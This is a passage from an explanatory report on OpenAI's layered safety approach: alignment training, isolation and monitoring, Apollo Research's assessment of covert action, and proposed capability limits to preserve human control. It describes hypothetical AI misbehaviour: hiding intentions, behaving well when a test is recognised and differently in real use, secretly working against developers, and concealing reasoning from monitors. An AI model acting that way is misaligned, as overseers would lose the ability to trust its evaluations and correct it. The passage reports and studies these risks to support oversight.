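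These layers help less if they share a weakness. For example, a model that was good at hiding its intentions might defeat both alignment training and monitoring. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports a related warning from David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. He warned that a model might recognise an alignment test, behave well to get a good score, and act differently in real use.

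In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said the company could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it depended heavily on isolation and monitoring. These restrictions make training a model easier to justify, because the developer doesn't have to trust the model's judgement. But they loosen when people use the model for practical work, and OpenAI expects alignment to matter more then.

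In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI agreed to let an outside assessor, Apollo Research, investigate whether its models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The evidence for all four would come from existing models, and a more capable successor might conceal its reasoning better.

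At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders proposed a way to limit this problem. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they wanted the industry to limit how far AI can surpass human abilities until developers show that their safeguards are sufficient. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI's leaders warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. Smaller steps would give people a better chance of checking each successor, but only if the developers who were ahead agreed to wait.
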